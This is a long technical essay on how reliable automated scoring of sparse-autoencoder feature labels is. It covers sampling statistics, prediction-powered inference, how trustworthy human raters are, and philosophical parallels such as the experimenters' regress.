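Even a scorer that reads the labels can grade the same feature differently each time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested how much scores depend on four choices in the pipeline: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the labels, and the labels' exact wording. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, which covered about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

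The table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the setting changes. When it is about 0, a feature's score under one setting does not help predict its score under another. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
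|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Scores can reasonably vary somewhat with the texts, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two collections of general web text, and a new random draw from one collection should change them very little. The labels can't easily explain these changes either, since their meanings stayed similar.

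Together, the four choices influenced scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11 percent, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50 percent. A slightly better score reported for a new SAE may therefore be due to a lucky draw.

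This limits how well a human sample can be used to validate an automated scorer. A score's correlation with any other measure, including human grades, can't exceed the square root of the score's own reliability. If detection has a reliability of 0.18 across draws, its correlation with human grades on a fresh draw can be at most about 0.42. This doesn't contradict the 0.59 from the 81-label study, which used other SAEs and settings. But a validation based on one draw can look better than it would on the next.

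Average scores are much steadier than lists of the top-scoring features. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another only about as much as two random lists would. People can therefore more safely vouch for a scorer's average over many labels than for its choice of the best ten.

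The results for fuzzing are harder to reconcile. Of the scorers in the 81-label study, fuzzing agreed best with people, but in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* its scores changed a lot when the labels were merely reworded. The two studies calculated the fuzzing score differently, and intraclass correlation, like kappa, is low when the items are all of similar quality. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also measures only whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. Fuzzing's good result with 81 labels needs to be replicated before anyone relies on fuzzing alone.

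### Features of untrained networks

Accurate high scores can also mislead. Chen cites a 2026 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for the finding that the usual metrics give good scores to SAEs on networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing from text.

A scorer can be right to give a label a high score even if the model never learned the concept. A random network still turns "stop" into different numbers from "go", so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "stop", and the label "the word stop" would predict well when it fires. A human rater would also be right to pass that label. Many readers take a high score to mean that researchers have found a concept the model learned and uses, but neither the scorer nor the rater has tested that.

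Tests of how a feature affects the model's output come closer to addressing the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that features from a trained SAE scored better on their intervention test than features from an SAE with random weights. The language model was trained in both cases, so this is a different control from running the same test on an untrained language model, which would address the problem directly.

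### Shuffled labels and fresh text

The preprint that exposed the shortcuts also contains the best argument for automated scorers. Chen collected new test passages for 49 of the GPT-2 features by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random points, so the activation peak could fall anywhere in the window. On these passages, the best single guess about the peak's position had a correlation of only 0.015 with the real activations.

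Two scorers then predicted the activation of every token, first with each feature's own label and then with another feature's label. Any predictive skill that remains after the swap can't come from the label.

| Scorer | Own label | Shuffled label | Features where the own label did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, an open model | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

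Both scorers clearly used the labels. Jev's scores were lower here than on the stored snippets, where they averaged 0.478, but it ranked the features in a similar order on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). Chen's preplanned test did not show that the centred peaks distort that order. The snippets may therefore inflate scores without changing the ranking much, although data from one scorer and 49 features can't rule out a smaller distortion.

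Chen sensibly proposes treating a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats every rule that doesn't use the labels on the same items, and shuffling the labels removes its advantage. Both checks take few resources and can be run without human involvement.

Shuffled-label tests don't show that a scorer can tell a good label from a slightly wrong one, because a shuffled label is usually about something else entirely. Swapping labels between similar features would be a harder test, as it is for human raters. Shuffling also can't reveal whether a scorer handles long, qualified labels badly.

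People are most useful for those finer judgments, provided they do the same task as the scorer. Jin and colleagues came close to a good design, because their annotators predicted activations on unseen passages and the recorded activations supplied the right answers, as in the intruder test. Researchers could improve it by giving people and the scorer the same machine-written labels, some of them swapped or made slightly too broad, and by adding weak activations and near misses to the passages. They could then report how often people and the scorer were each right and how often they agreed, and correct statistically for any remaining bias in the scorer. The study took 1,350 human predictions, so most research groups could afford a better one of the same size.

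## What a reviewed sample says about millions of unread labels

Reviewers who check 300 randomly chosen labels out of a million can make a fair estimate of how many of the million would fail the same check, even though they have read only 0.03 percent of the collection. The precision of the estimate depends on how many labels they read and hardly at all on the size of the collection.

### Sampling error

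Suppose a share p of the N labels in a collection would fail, and reviewers check n of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the failure rate in the sample and the true rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Only the second factor depends on the size of the collection. For 300 labels it is 0.99 in a collection of 16,000 and above 0.999 in a collection of a million, so statisticians usually drop it. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. If the true failure rate is 20 percent, the margins are:

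| Labels checked | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 |
| 300 | ±4.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so the first few hundred checks are by far the best value.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found 19 failures among 50 labels, a rate of 38 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 52 percent using Wilson's method, which is suited to small samples. For an SAE with 16,000 features, that is between 4,200 and 8,300 bad labels. The interval assumes a random sample, but these labels were for the SAE's first 50 features. Feature numbering is usually arbitrary, so this probably made little difference, though a random sample would have taken no extra work. The interval also applies only to this SAE, this explainer and this demanding standard.

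Reading more texts per label does not make up for reviewing too few labels. Each annotator in the study by Jin and colleagues made 450 predictions, but these covered only 30 features, and predictions about the same feature tend to be right or wrong together. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2 (an invented figure), the 450 predictions would estimate an average over all features only about as precisely as 118 independent ones.

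### When reviewers find no failures

When a sample has no failures, the rule of three gives a better measure of uncertainty than the usual standard error formula, which wrongly gives zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random labels all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95 percent interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read about operations with no reported complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

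If reviewers find no failures in 300 labels, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 10,000 wrong labels in a million. Lowering that upper limit to 100 wrong labels in a million would take 30,000 checks without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate and should not be used as an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, warns that the rule can make some unobserved harms seem more frequent than they are. A group with only 60 checked labels gets a limit of 5 percent even if all its labels are correct. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises against using such limits as cautious inputs to further calculations and recommends using whatever else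 is known about the rate.

Every study described so far that looked closely at machine-written labels found bad ones, so 300 passes in a row should make researchers suspicious of the check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harm. If raters notice only one bad label in three, finding no failures in 300 labels is still consistent with a true failure rate of 3 percent, or 30,000 wrong labels in a million.

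### What an average leaves out

An estimated failure rate of 20 percent does not show which of the unread labels are bad. Reviewing a few hundred labels leaves every other label in the collection as likely to be bad as it was before.

This matters most for rare features. Suppose that 100 features in a million matter for safety. A random sample of 300 has about a 3 percent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 percent chance, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 labels, and those would typically include only three of the 100. If all 100 labels were wrong, the overall failure rate would rise by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for any practical sample to detect.

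The failure rate among labels can also differ from the failure rate that users experience. Someone who reads the labels on a transcript sees those of common features repeatedly and never sees most of the others. In another invented example, 1 percent of features produce half of all firings. Half of these features have bad labels, compared with 10 percent of the rest. A random sample of labels would put the failure rate at about 10 percent, but 30 percent of the labels that appear on a transcript would be bad. Reviewers who want to know the failure rate on transcripts should sample firings at random and check the labels that come up.

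### Labels found by searching

When an auditor searches the labels for a word such as "deception", the results can be much worse than the collection as a whole.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of a million features track deception. The explainer labels 80 of them correctly and wrongly gives a deception label to 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Labelled as deception | Labelled as something else |
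|---|---|---|
| Tracks deception | 80 | 20 |
| Does not | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 80 of about 1,080 search results, or 7 percent, are correct. A random spot-check would probably miss the problem. If the explainer made no other mistakes, 99.9 percent of the labels in the collection would be correct, and a sample of 300 would contain no wrong label 74 percent of the time.

If π is the share of features that track the concept, s the share of these with the right label, and f the share of other features that wrongly get it, the share of correct search results is

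πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, f affects the share of deception labels that are correct far more than s does. If the explainer had found all 100 deception features, that share would rise only from 7 to 9 percent. With a tenth as many false deception labels, it would rise to 44 percent. *The First Positive* describes the same effect in a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, so only 4.9 percent of positive results are correct.

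The quality of search results in practice depends on f, which none of the studies described so far measured for a safety concept. Many of the false deception labels will belong to features for related things, such as magic tricks or fraud trials, because an explainer doesn't assign labels at random. A reader can spot some of these from the label alone but would have to check the examples to catch the others. At five minutes per result, checking all 1,080 would take 90 hours.

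### Conclusions that use several labels

An explanation of a model's behaviour often combines many labels. One feature might detect a question about medicine, another a request for a dose, and a third might push the model towards refusing. If the explanation needs ten labels and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent, if the errors are independent.

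| Labels needed | Each 80% reliable | Each 90% reliable | Each 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 82% |

The errors are probably not independent, since one explainer wrote all the labels from the same kind of examples. The chance that all ten labels in an explanation are right could be as high as 90 percent if errors tend to occur together in the same explanations, or lower than 35 percent if they rarely do. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one can be as large as the sum of the separate chances, so each label would have to be 99.5 percent reliable for us to be 95 percent sure of all ten.

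Some conclusions hold even if a few labels are wrong. If an explanation needs at least seven of its ten labels to be correct, and each label is 90 percent likely to be correct, the explanation holds about 99 percent of the time, again assuming independence. Researchers could list the labels that must be correct for their conclusion to hold, so that reviewers can check those first.

### Reading every label

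Reviewing a million labels at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 working years of 2,000 hours. At the same rate, the 12 million active features in the largest SAE from Templeton and colleagues would take 500 working years. A thorough check, estimated earlier at nine hours per label, would take 4,500 working years for a million labels.

A large company could pay for forty-two years of work. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, it would cost about $4.2 million, and 42 people could finish in a year. But each new model or SAE brings a new set of features, so the work would have to start again. Reading each label once would also leave many errors. If readers misjudged 5 percent of the labels, 50,000 would have the wrong verdict.

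Paying for better labels instead is also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which would be $390,000 to $1.7 million for a million features, and its labels scored no better than Delphi's.

### Stratified sampling

Reviewers can make better use of a limited number of checks by dividing the labels into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. If stratum h contains a share W_h of all labels and a fraction p_h of its sampled labels fail, the estimated overall failure rate is Σ W_h p_h.

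Sampling separately from the labels a scorer passes and those it fails only slightly improves the precision of the estimated overall share of bad labels. Suppose a scorer passes 900,000 labels, of which 10 percent are bad, and fails 100,000, of which 60 percent are bad. A simple random sample of 300 has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Taking 270 labels from the first group and 30 from the second lowers it to 1.9. The main benefit is that reviewers can read more labels from a small group they care about. With 150 checks in each group, the standard error for the failed labels drops from about 9 points to 4, while the overall estimate becomes only slightly less precise.

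Each stratum needs a large enough sample of its own. According to the drug-safety guide, the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If reviewers split 300 checks equally among six strata and find no failures, the limit for each stratum is 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the whole set if all 300 labels had been drawn at random from it.

Researchers can choose strata using properties they can calculate before anyone reads a label. One candidate is token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its most common token. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the best label for each feature scored 92 percent on average when the concentration was at least half, but only 77 percent when it was below a tenth. Each group had only five features, so this is at most a hint. Another candidate is whether a feature is output-side.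 Parkhamchuk and Payne report that about 15 percent of the features they looked at are output-side, and that automated methods mislabel all of them.

Strata also help with checking a scorer, because a single correction for the whole collection can be wrong for every part of it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating a judge model's true-positive and false-positive rates separately for different regions of the data. For example, a scorer might be reliable for features that fire on one word but poor at judging grammatical ones.

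Stratifying the sample by label cannot solve the problem of mislabelled safety features. If the explainer labels a deception feature "business correspondence", the feature goes into the business stratum, where it is as hard to find as before.

### Checking the labels a conclusion uses

A conclusion that uses ten labels depends much more on the quality of those ten than on the average quality of a million. Researchers can check the ten thoroughly by examining weak activations and near misses and by intervening on the model. At nine hours per label, this takes 90 hours. The 35 percent in the earlier example is then largely irrelevant, because researchers no longer have to rely on average reliability.

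Targeted checks can support a positive claim, such as that a certain feature made the model refuse. They give much weaker support to a negative claim, such as that no deception feature was active. In the search example, an auditor could judge all 1,080 results correctly and still miss the 20 deception features with other labels. Sampling the rest of the collection would not help much, because those 20 are among nearly a million others.

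An auditor can look for features related to deception without labels, by running the model on deceptive and honest texts and ranking features by how well their activations separate the two. But a feature that tracks a behaviour does not necessarily contribute to it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, in which Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by activations barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the model's internal state much less.

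They picked that example afterwards to illustrate the point, but their broader results agree with it. They also used gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the model's internal state, to predict the effect of switching off a feature. Across four combinations of model and SAE, the gradients gave the right direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases where switching off the feature had any effect. Predictions based on how activations varied with the output were right in only 17 to 35 percent. An auditor who wants to find unlabelled deception features should therefore rank features by their effect on the model's output as well as by their activations, and then have people examine the top features on each list. This could still miss features that matter only in situations the test texts don't cover.

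### Combining human checks with automated scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that uses a small set of human verdicts to correct a large set of machine verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that it produces valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model making the predictions.

Let Y_i be 1 if people pass label i and 0 if they fail it, and let f_i be the scorer's verdict on the same label. People check n labels chosen at random. The scorer also grades N other labels, with verdicts f̃_j. The estimated share of labels that people would pass is

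θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f̃_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the scorer's pass rate on the labels that nobody read. The second is the average difference between people and the scorer on the labels that both judged. If the scorer is too generous by 15 percentage points, the second term subtracts 15 points. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var(θ̂) = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

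When N is large, the first part is close to zero. The rest depends on how much the scorer's errors vary from label to label, so the method helps most when the scorer and people nearly always agree, or nearly always differ by the same amount.

As an illustration, suppose that people check 300 labels and pass 75 percent, while the scorer passes 90 percent of the same labels and of the rest. The two disagree on 18 percent of the labels they share:

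| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 73.5% | 16.5% |
| Scorer fails | 1.5% | 8.5% |

The PPI estimate is 90 − 15 = 75 percent, with a standard error of √(0.1575 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points. The human checks alone would have given the same estimate with a standard error of √(0.1875 / 300), or 2.5 points. The scorer's verdicts on a million labels therefore improve precision about as much as 57 extra human checks would, and those checks would take a person less than five hours.

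This doesn't require scoring the whole collection. With 10,000 scored labels, the standard error would still be 2.3 points, and detection and fuzzing with the cheaper scorer would cost about $126 at the prices given earlier.

If the disagreement rose to 21 percent, the gain would disappear, and beyond that this version of PPI would do worse than the human checks alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the scorer's verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

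θ̂_λ = (1/n) Σ Y_i + λ [(1/N) Σ f̃_j − (1/n) Σ f_i]

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 removes the scorer's contribution. In the example, the best λ is about two thirds, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the tuned version saves a share of human checks roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human ones. When both give only pass or fail, no other unbiased method can save more in large samples. In the example, the scorer and people agree on 82 percent of labels, but the correlation is only 0.46, so the saving is about 21 percent.

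| Correlation with people | Human checks saved | Standard error with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 10% | 2.4 points |
| 0.46 | 21% | 2.2 points |
| 0.69 | 48% | 1.8 points |
| 0.90 | 81% | 1.1 points |

The correlations of 0.32 and 0.69 are for embedding and fuzzing, respectively, in the 81-label study. They are rank correlations with averaged grades, so the reduction in human work could be quite different for pass-or-fail verdicts. Still, if fuzzing did as well elsewhere, PPI could nearly halve that work.

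A larger reduction in human verdicts seems unlikely when the explainer and the scorer are similar models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human verdicts by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. They studied question answering and chatbot responses, but the proof covers any output that is either right or wrong, so it also applies to labels that are graded that way.

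PPI also helps less when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction has the greatest advantage over human checks alone when the true rate is near 50 percent. Reviewers who want to confirm that fewer than 1 percent of labels fail can expect less help from PPI.

If the alternative is trusting the scorer alone, the correction is more valuable than its modest saving suggests. In the example, a million automated verdicts would give a pass rate of 90 percent with a margin of error below a tenth of a point, but that rate would be 15 points too high. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found this problem in real machine translation data. When they calculated 95 percent intervals for the difference in quality between two systems using only a language-model judge's scores, the intervals contained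 the true difference about 30 percent of the time. With PPI, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

Their results also suggest that reviewers can compare two explainers more precisely by judging both explainers' labels for the same features. Comparisons of two translation systems were almost always more precise when people scored both on the same inputs. With human scores alone, using different inputs increased the variance by between 16 and 181 percent on average, depending on the dataset. The standard PPI test can be overconfident when there are few human verdicts, so Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test.

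All of this assumes that the human verdict is correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) lists this as a limitation because expert labels can also be wrong, and Gao and colleagues do not model disagreement between raters. Suppose the raters in the example pass every correct label, but also pass half of the bad ones because they never see near misses. If they pass 75 percent of the labels, the formula for planted wrong labels shows that only 50 percent are correct. PPI would still estimate 75 percent, and more checks by the same raters would only narrow the interval around that estimate.

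## Whether human review can end the regress

Prediction-powered inference adjusts a scorer's verdicts to match human ones, but it gives no reason to trust the human verdicts. If we trust them because raters did well in a study, we then need a reason to believe the researchers knew the right answers, so human review hasn't ended the regress.

### The regress argument

Philosophers call the general problem the epistemic regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces it with two bad reasons for believing that a man called Fred will die soon. The first is that Fred has cancer, but this is only a hunch. The second is that Fred has a short lifeline on his palm, which may well be true, but nobody has grounds for thinking that palm lines are related to length of life. The examples suggest that to be justified in believing P because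 of evidence E, a person needs justification for believing E and for believing that E makes P probable.

With labels, the second part is the main difficulty. Nobody doubts that the scorer gave a label 0.9, but it is unclear whether that score makes the label probably right. Simple rules outscored language models without reading any label, which is a good reason to question whether it does.

The second part is more controversial. Some philosophers think it is enough that E in fact makes P probable. On their view, a person has to show this connection only when defending the claim that the belief is justified. This would help someone who privately relies on labels from a good pipeline, but not an auditor, whose job is to defend such claims to other people.

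If every belief needs a reason, the reasons either go on forever, circle back to the belief they were meant to support, or stop at something that needs no further reason. Foundationalists choose the last option because they think finite people can't complete an infinite chain of reasoning and a belief can't support itself. This argument shows only that if any beliefs are justified, some must be foundational, but few people want to conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything.

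### Four answers applied to raters

Foundationalists need beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. Aristotle held that some knowledge must be "independent of demonstration", and a common modern example is a person's belief that she has a headache. Similarly, a rater who reads "espresso" beside the label "coffee" needs no argument to know that the label seems to her to fit. But that belief is about how one text strikes her, and to conclude that the label fits the feature, she also has to assume something about how the texts were chosen and what the feature does elsewhere. Descartes's search for beliefs that can't be mistaken faces a related difficulty, because there seem to be too few of them to support much else.

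Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of what a person believes, so support doesn't have to run in one direction. A human verdict would then be one piece of evidence beside the recorded activations, the scorer's grade and the results of interventions, and the others could outweigh it. The weakness is that verdicts can all agree and all be wrong. *The Structure of Justification*, an overview of the debate, finds that coherentists and infinitists both have trouble connecting justification with truth. This is a practical problem for labels, because an explainer, a scorer and a rater working from the same snippets could easily agree on "drinks" for a feature that fires only on coffee.

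Infinitists, such as Peter Klein, accept that the chain of reasons never ends. They require a person to be able to give a further reason that doesn't repeat an earlier one, but not to recite the whole chain. Reviewers can do this for a while by adding weak activations, then near misses, then a second rater, then a test of the second rater. In practice they stop when the money runs out, and infinitism gives them no particular reason to make a person's judgment the final check.

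Reliabilists tie justification to how often a method produces true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* mentions a foundationalist version, in which a belief can be basic because a reliable faculty produced it. On this view, the rater would not have to defend her verdict if people who make such judgements are usually right. This answer suits spot-checks best because it turns the question into one about error rates. But it gives people no special status, so a scorer that made fewer mistakes than raters on the same task would be the better stopping point. Finding out which makes fewer mistakes requires an answer key that comes from neither.

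### The case for people

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" for interpretability, and accept language models as evaluators only insofar as their judgements correlate strongly with human ones. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, and so can tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't. Under this definition, human performance is what they want to measure, so if people can't do the task, the feature isn't interpretable, however well a language model does.

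A similar argument applies to labels, since their purpose is to inform human readers. Suppose an explainer produced strings of odd symbols that let a scorer predict activations perfectly but meant nothing to human readers. An auditor could not use these labels, however high they scored.

Both arguments are sound, but they only establish people as the judges of whether a label is understandable, not of whether it is true of the feature. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, people answer the questions, but recorded activations determine which answers are correct.

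The human standard can also vary from person to person. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the intruder test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. People mostly did better than the model, which Paulo and Belrose welcome as a sign that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. When they compared Claude with two people separately on 40 features, the correlation was 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other, so Claude looks like a good substitute for the first person and a mediocre one for the second. Each feature had only three to five rounds in that comparison, so luck may explain the difference.

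### What comes between the rater and the feature

A rater sees texts that software selected, not the feature itself, and answers a question that a researcher framed, so anyone who relies on her verdict relies on the software and the researcher too. Raters also make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often for pictures but hardly at all for feature labels.

Paid raters may also give the task to a language model, so a check recorded as human may have been done by a machine. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of online surveys with 250 participants. The share of responses written with a language model's help ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. In a separate survey of about 800 Prolific users, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said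 they had used language models for some of their survey work.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, by contrast, describes a preprint in which fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16 percent of 400 responses. Prolific funded the study and developed its detection tool.

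These figures measure different things. The third of Prolific users includes people who used a chatbot only once, who may not have contributed any detectable text to a sample of responses. None of the studies is about feature labels, and in many SAE studies the raters have been researchers. The crowdworkers who judged photographs for Oikarinen and colleagues came from Mechanical Turk, but they spent about a second on each image and wrote nothing, so the 80 percent figure can't be applied to them. Reading 20 snippets and describing what they have in common is much more like answering an open survey question, and more tempting to delegate. If the rater only clicks "pass" or "fail", there is no text to check for chatbot use.

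Such delegation could make a scorer look better than it is. In the earlier prediction-powered inference example, people passed 75 percent of labels, the scorer passed 90 percent, and the two agreed on 82 percent. Suppose 30 percent of the human verdicts actually come from a model that grades exactly as the scorer does. The apparent human pass rate rises to 79.5 percent, so the corrected estimate is 4.5 points too high. Agreement rises to about 87 percent, which researchers who didn't know the cause would probably take as a good sign. They could avoid the problem by having people rate labels in supervised sessions, though this would limit them to fewer raters.

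### Whether the feature fired and whether the words fit

For a text x, let F(x) be 1 if a feature fires on x and 0 if not, and let C(x) be 1 if x fits the feature's label and 0 if not. Recall and precision both measure how well the label describes where the feature fires by comparing F(x) with C(x) over many texts.

Researchers can measure F(x) by running the text through the model and the SAE. If a rater is certain that a feature for oven temperatures fires on "roast at 200 degrees" but the recorded activation is zero, she is wrong. The record can still be questioned, because someone has to decide how strong an activation counts as firing, and software can have bugs. But anyone who has the model and the SAE can check the record by running the text again, and a rater's opinion would not help.

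C(x) depends on how people use words, so nothing inside the network determines whether "a flat white to go" fits the label "coffee". Language models predict such usage well because they learned from human writing, so a scorer can estimate C(x) for millions of texts. But if the scorer disagrees with a group of attentive, fluent readers about an ordinary word, the readers are right, because the scorer is meant to match usage like theirs. Human review therefore ends the regress for this one question, whether a text fits a label.

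Human reviewers can be wrong about whether an input fits a label, even when most of them agree, because the answer often depends on facts as well as the meanings of words. Most people may mistake a newt for a lizard, and a label such as "mistakes in organic chemistry" needs a chemist to check it.

Usage also leaves some questions open. Two raters who disagree about whether an oven temperature is a cooking instruction may both be using the words properly. If six out of ten raters say it is, researchers could record C(x) as 0.6 instead of forcing a yes or no. Many such values may mean that the label is vague, but careless rating can produce them too, so researchers would have to show some texts to the same raters twice. If a rater contradicts herself, the split is at least partly due to carelessness or uncertainty.

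People can't tell what a feature causes by reading its inputs. To find out, researchers have to switch the feature off or strengthen it and record how the output changes. People may then again have to judge whether the new output fits a description, for example whether a reply counts as a refusal.

Many spot-checks combine these questions by asking whether a label is correct. The rater can tell whether the words fit the texts in front of her, but has to guess where else the feature fires. A better design would ask only whether each text fits the label, without revealing which texts activate the feature. A computer would then compare the answers with F(x). The crowdworkers who judged photographs worked this way. Hiding the activations also keeps raters from stretching a label to cover a text just because they know the feature fired on it.

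### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a regress in experimental physics that closely resembles the one for scorers. As *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarizes it, a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. In the same way, a researcher might trust a scorer because it gives good labels high grades, and call the labels good because the scorer graded them highly.

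Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. Feiten recounts the dispute in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on Collins's work. The physicist Joseph Weber expected passing waves to make a large aluminium bar vibrate, and in 1969 he claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day with it. Six other experiments found no waves. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. The physicists could not tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they had built the detectors to find that out.

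Some of Weber's critics tried to settle the matter by calibration. They sent electrostatic pulses into their detectors and eventually persuaded him to do the same with his. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins objects that calibration assumes the test signal acts on the instrument almost exactly as the unknown signal would. One researcher challenged that assumption, arguing that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on all of it. In Collins's view, calibration helped to end the dispute because most physicists accepted the pulses as a substitute for such a wave, which limited how they could interpret the results. According to a Cardiff University summary of his work, the dispute ended around 1975, after physicists had published forthright negative interpretations of essentially ambiguous results.

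Planting wrong labels among real ones is a form of calibration, and Collins's objection applies to it whenever the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real mistakes.

Against Collins, Franklin argues that physicists can reasonably use calibration to validate results independently of how they interpret them, as Perovic (2017) reports in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. Feiten points out that when scientists judge an experiment by its author's reputation, as some did in Weber's case, this doesn't show that no scientific criteria existed. Collins denies arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

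Franklin's position seems stronger for feature labels than it was for gravitational waves. Weber had no independent record of when a wave had passed, but researchers can record F(x) before any rater or scorer makes a prediction, and that record can prove either of them wrong. The scorer's poor grades for expert labels created what looks like Collins's circle, since either the labels or the scorer could be at fault. Checking predictions on new texts against F(x) could show which it is.

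Collins's argument is stronger where no comparable record exists. Suppose one tool describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested, and another tool, applied to the same internal state, does not. To decide which tool is better, researchers would first need to know whether the model suspects this.

### What thermometers did to the sense of heat

Early thermometry had a similar circularity, but scientists made progress anyway. *Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang, 2015) explains that nobody could test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter without a thermometer they already trusted.

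The first standard for temperature was the human sense of hot and cold. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture slides on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes what came next. People built thermoscopes, which showed whether one thing was hotter than another but gave no numbers. They used these to find events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling under controlled conditions, and then marked numerical scales between those temperatures.

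The instruments had to agree reasonably well with sensation, or nobody would have accepted them as measuring heat. But they could correct sensation too. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. Chang concludes that sensation deserves respect as the earlier standard but has no "unconditional authority". He calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first.

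Label checking has followed a similar course. Researchers justified the first scorers partly by showing that people preferred high-scoring labels. They then used recorded activations to find mistakes people would have missed, such as a "coffee" label on a feature that also fires on "coffin". This correction does not undermine itself, because it relies on texts the raters had not seen.

The thermoscope can show that the water has one temperature, but not that the water feels the same to both hands. Similarly, recorded activations can show that a rater is wrong about where a feature fires, but not about what the word "coffee" covers. Human judgement therefore still has a role in checking labels, whereas sensation has largely lost its role in measuring temperature.

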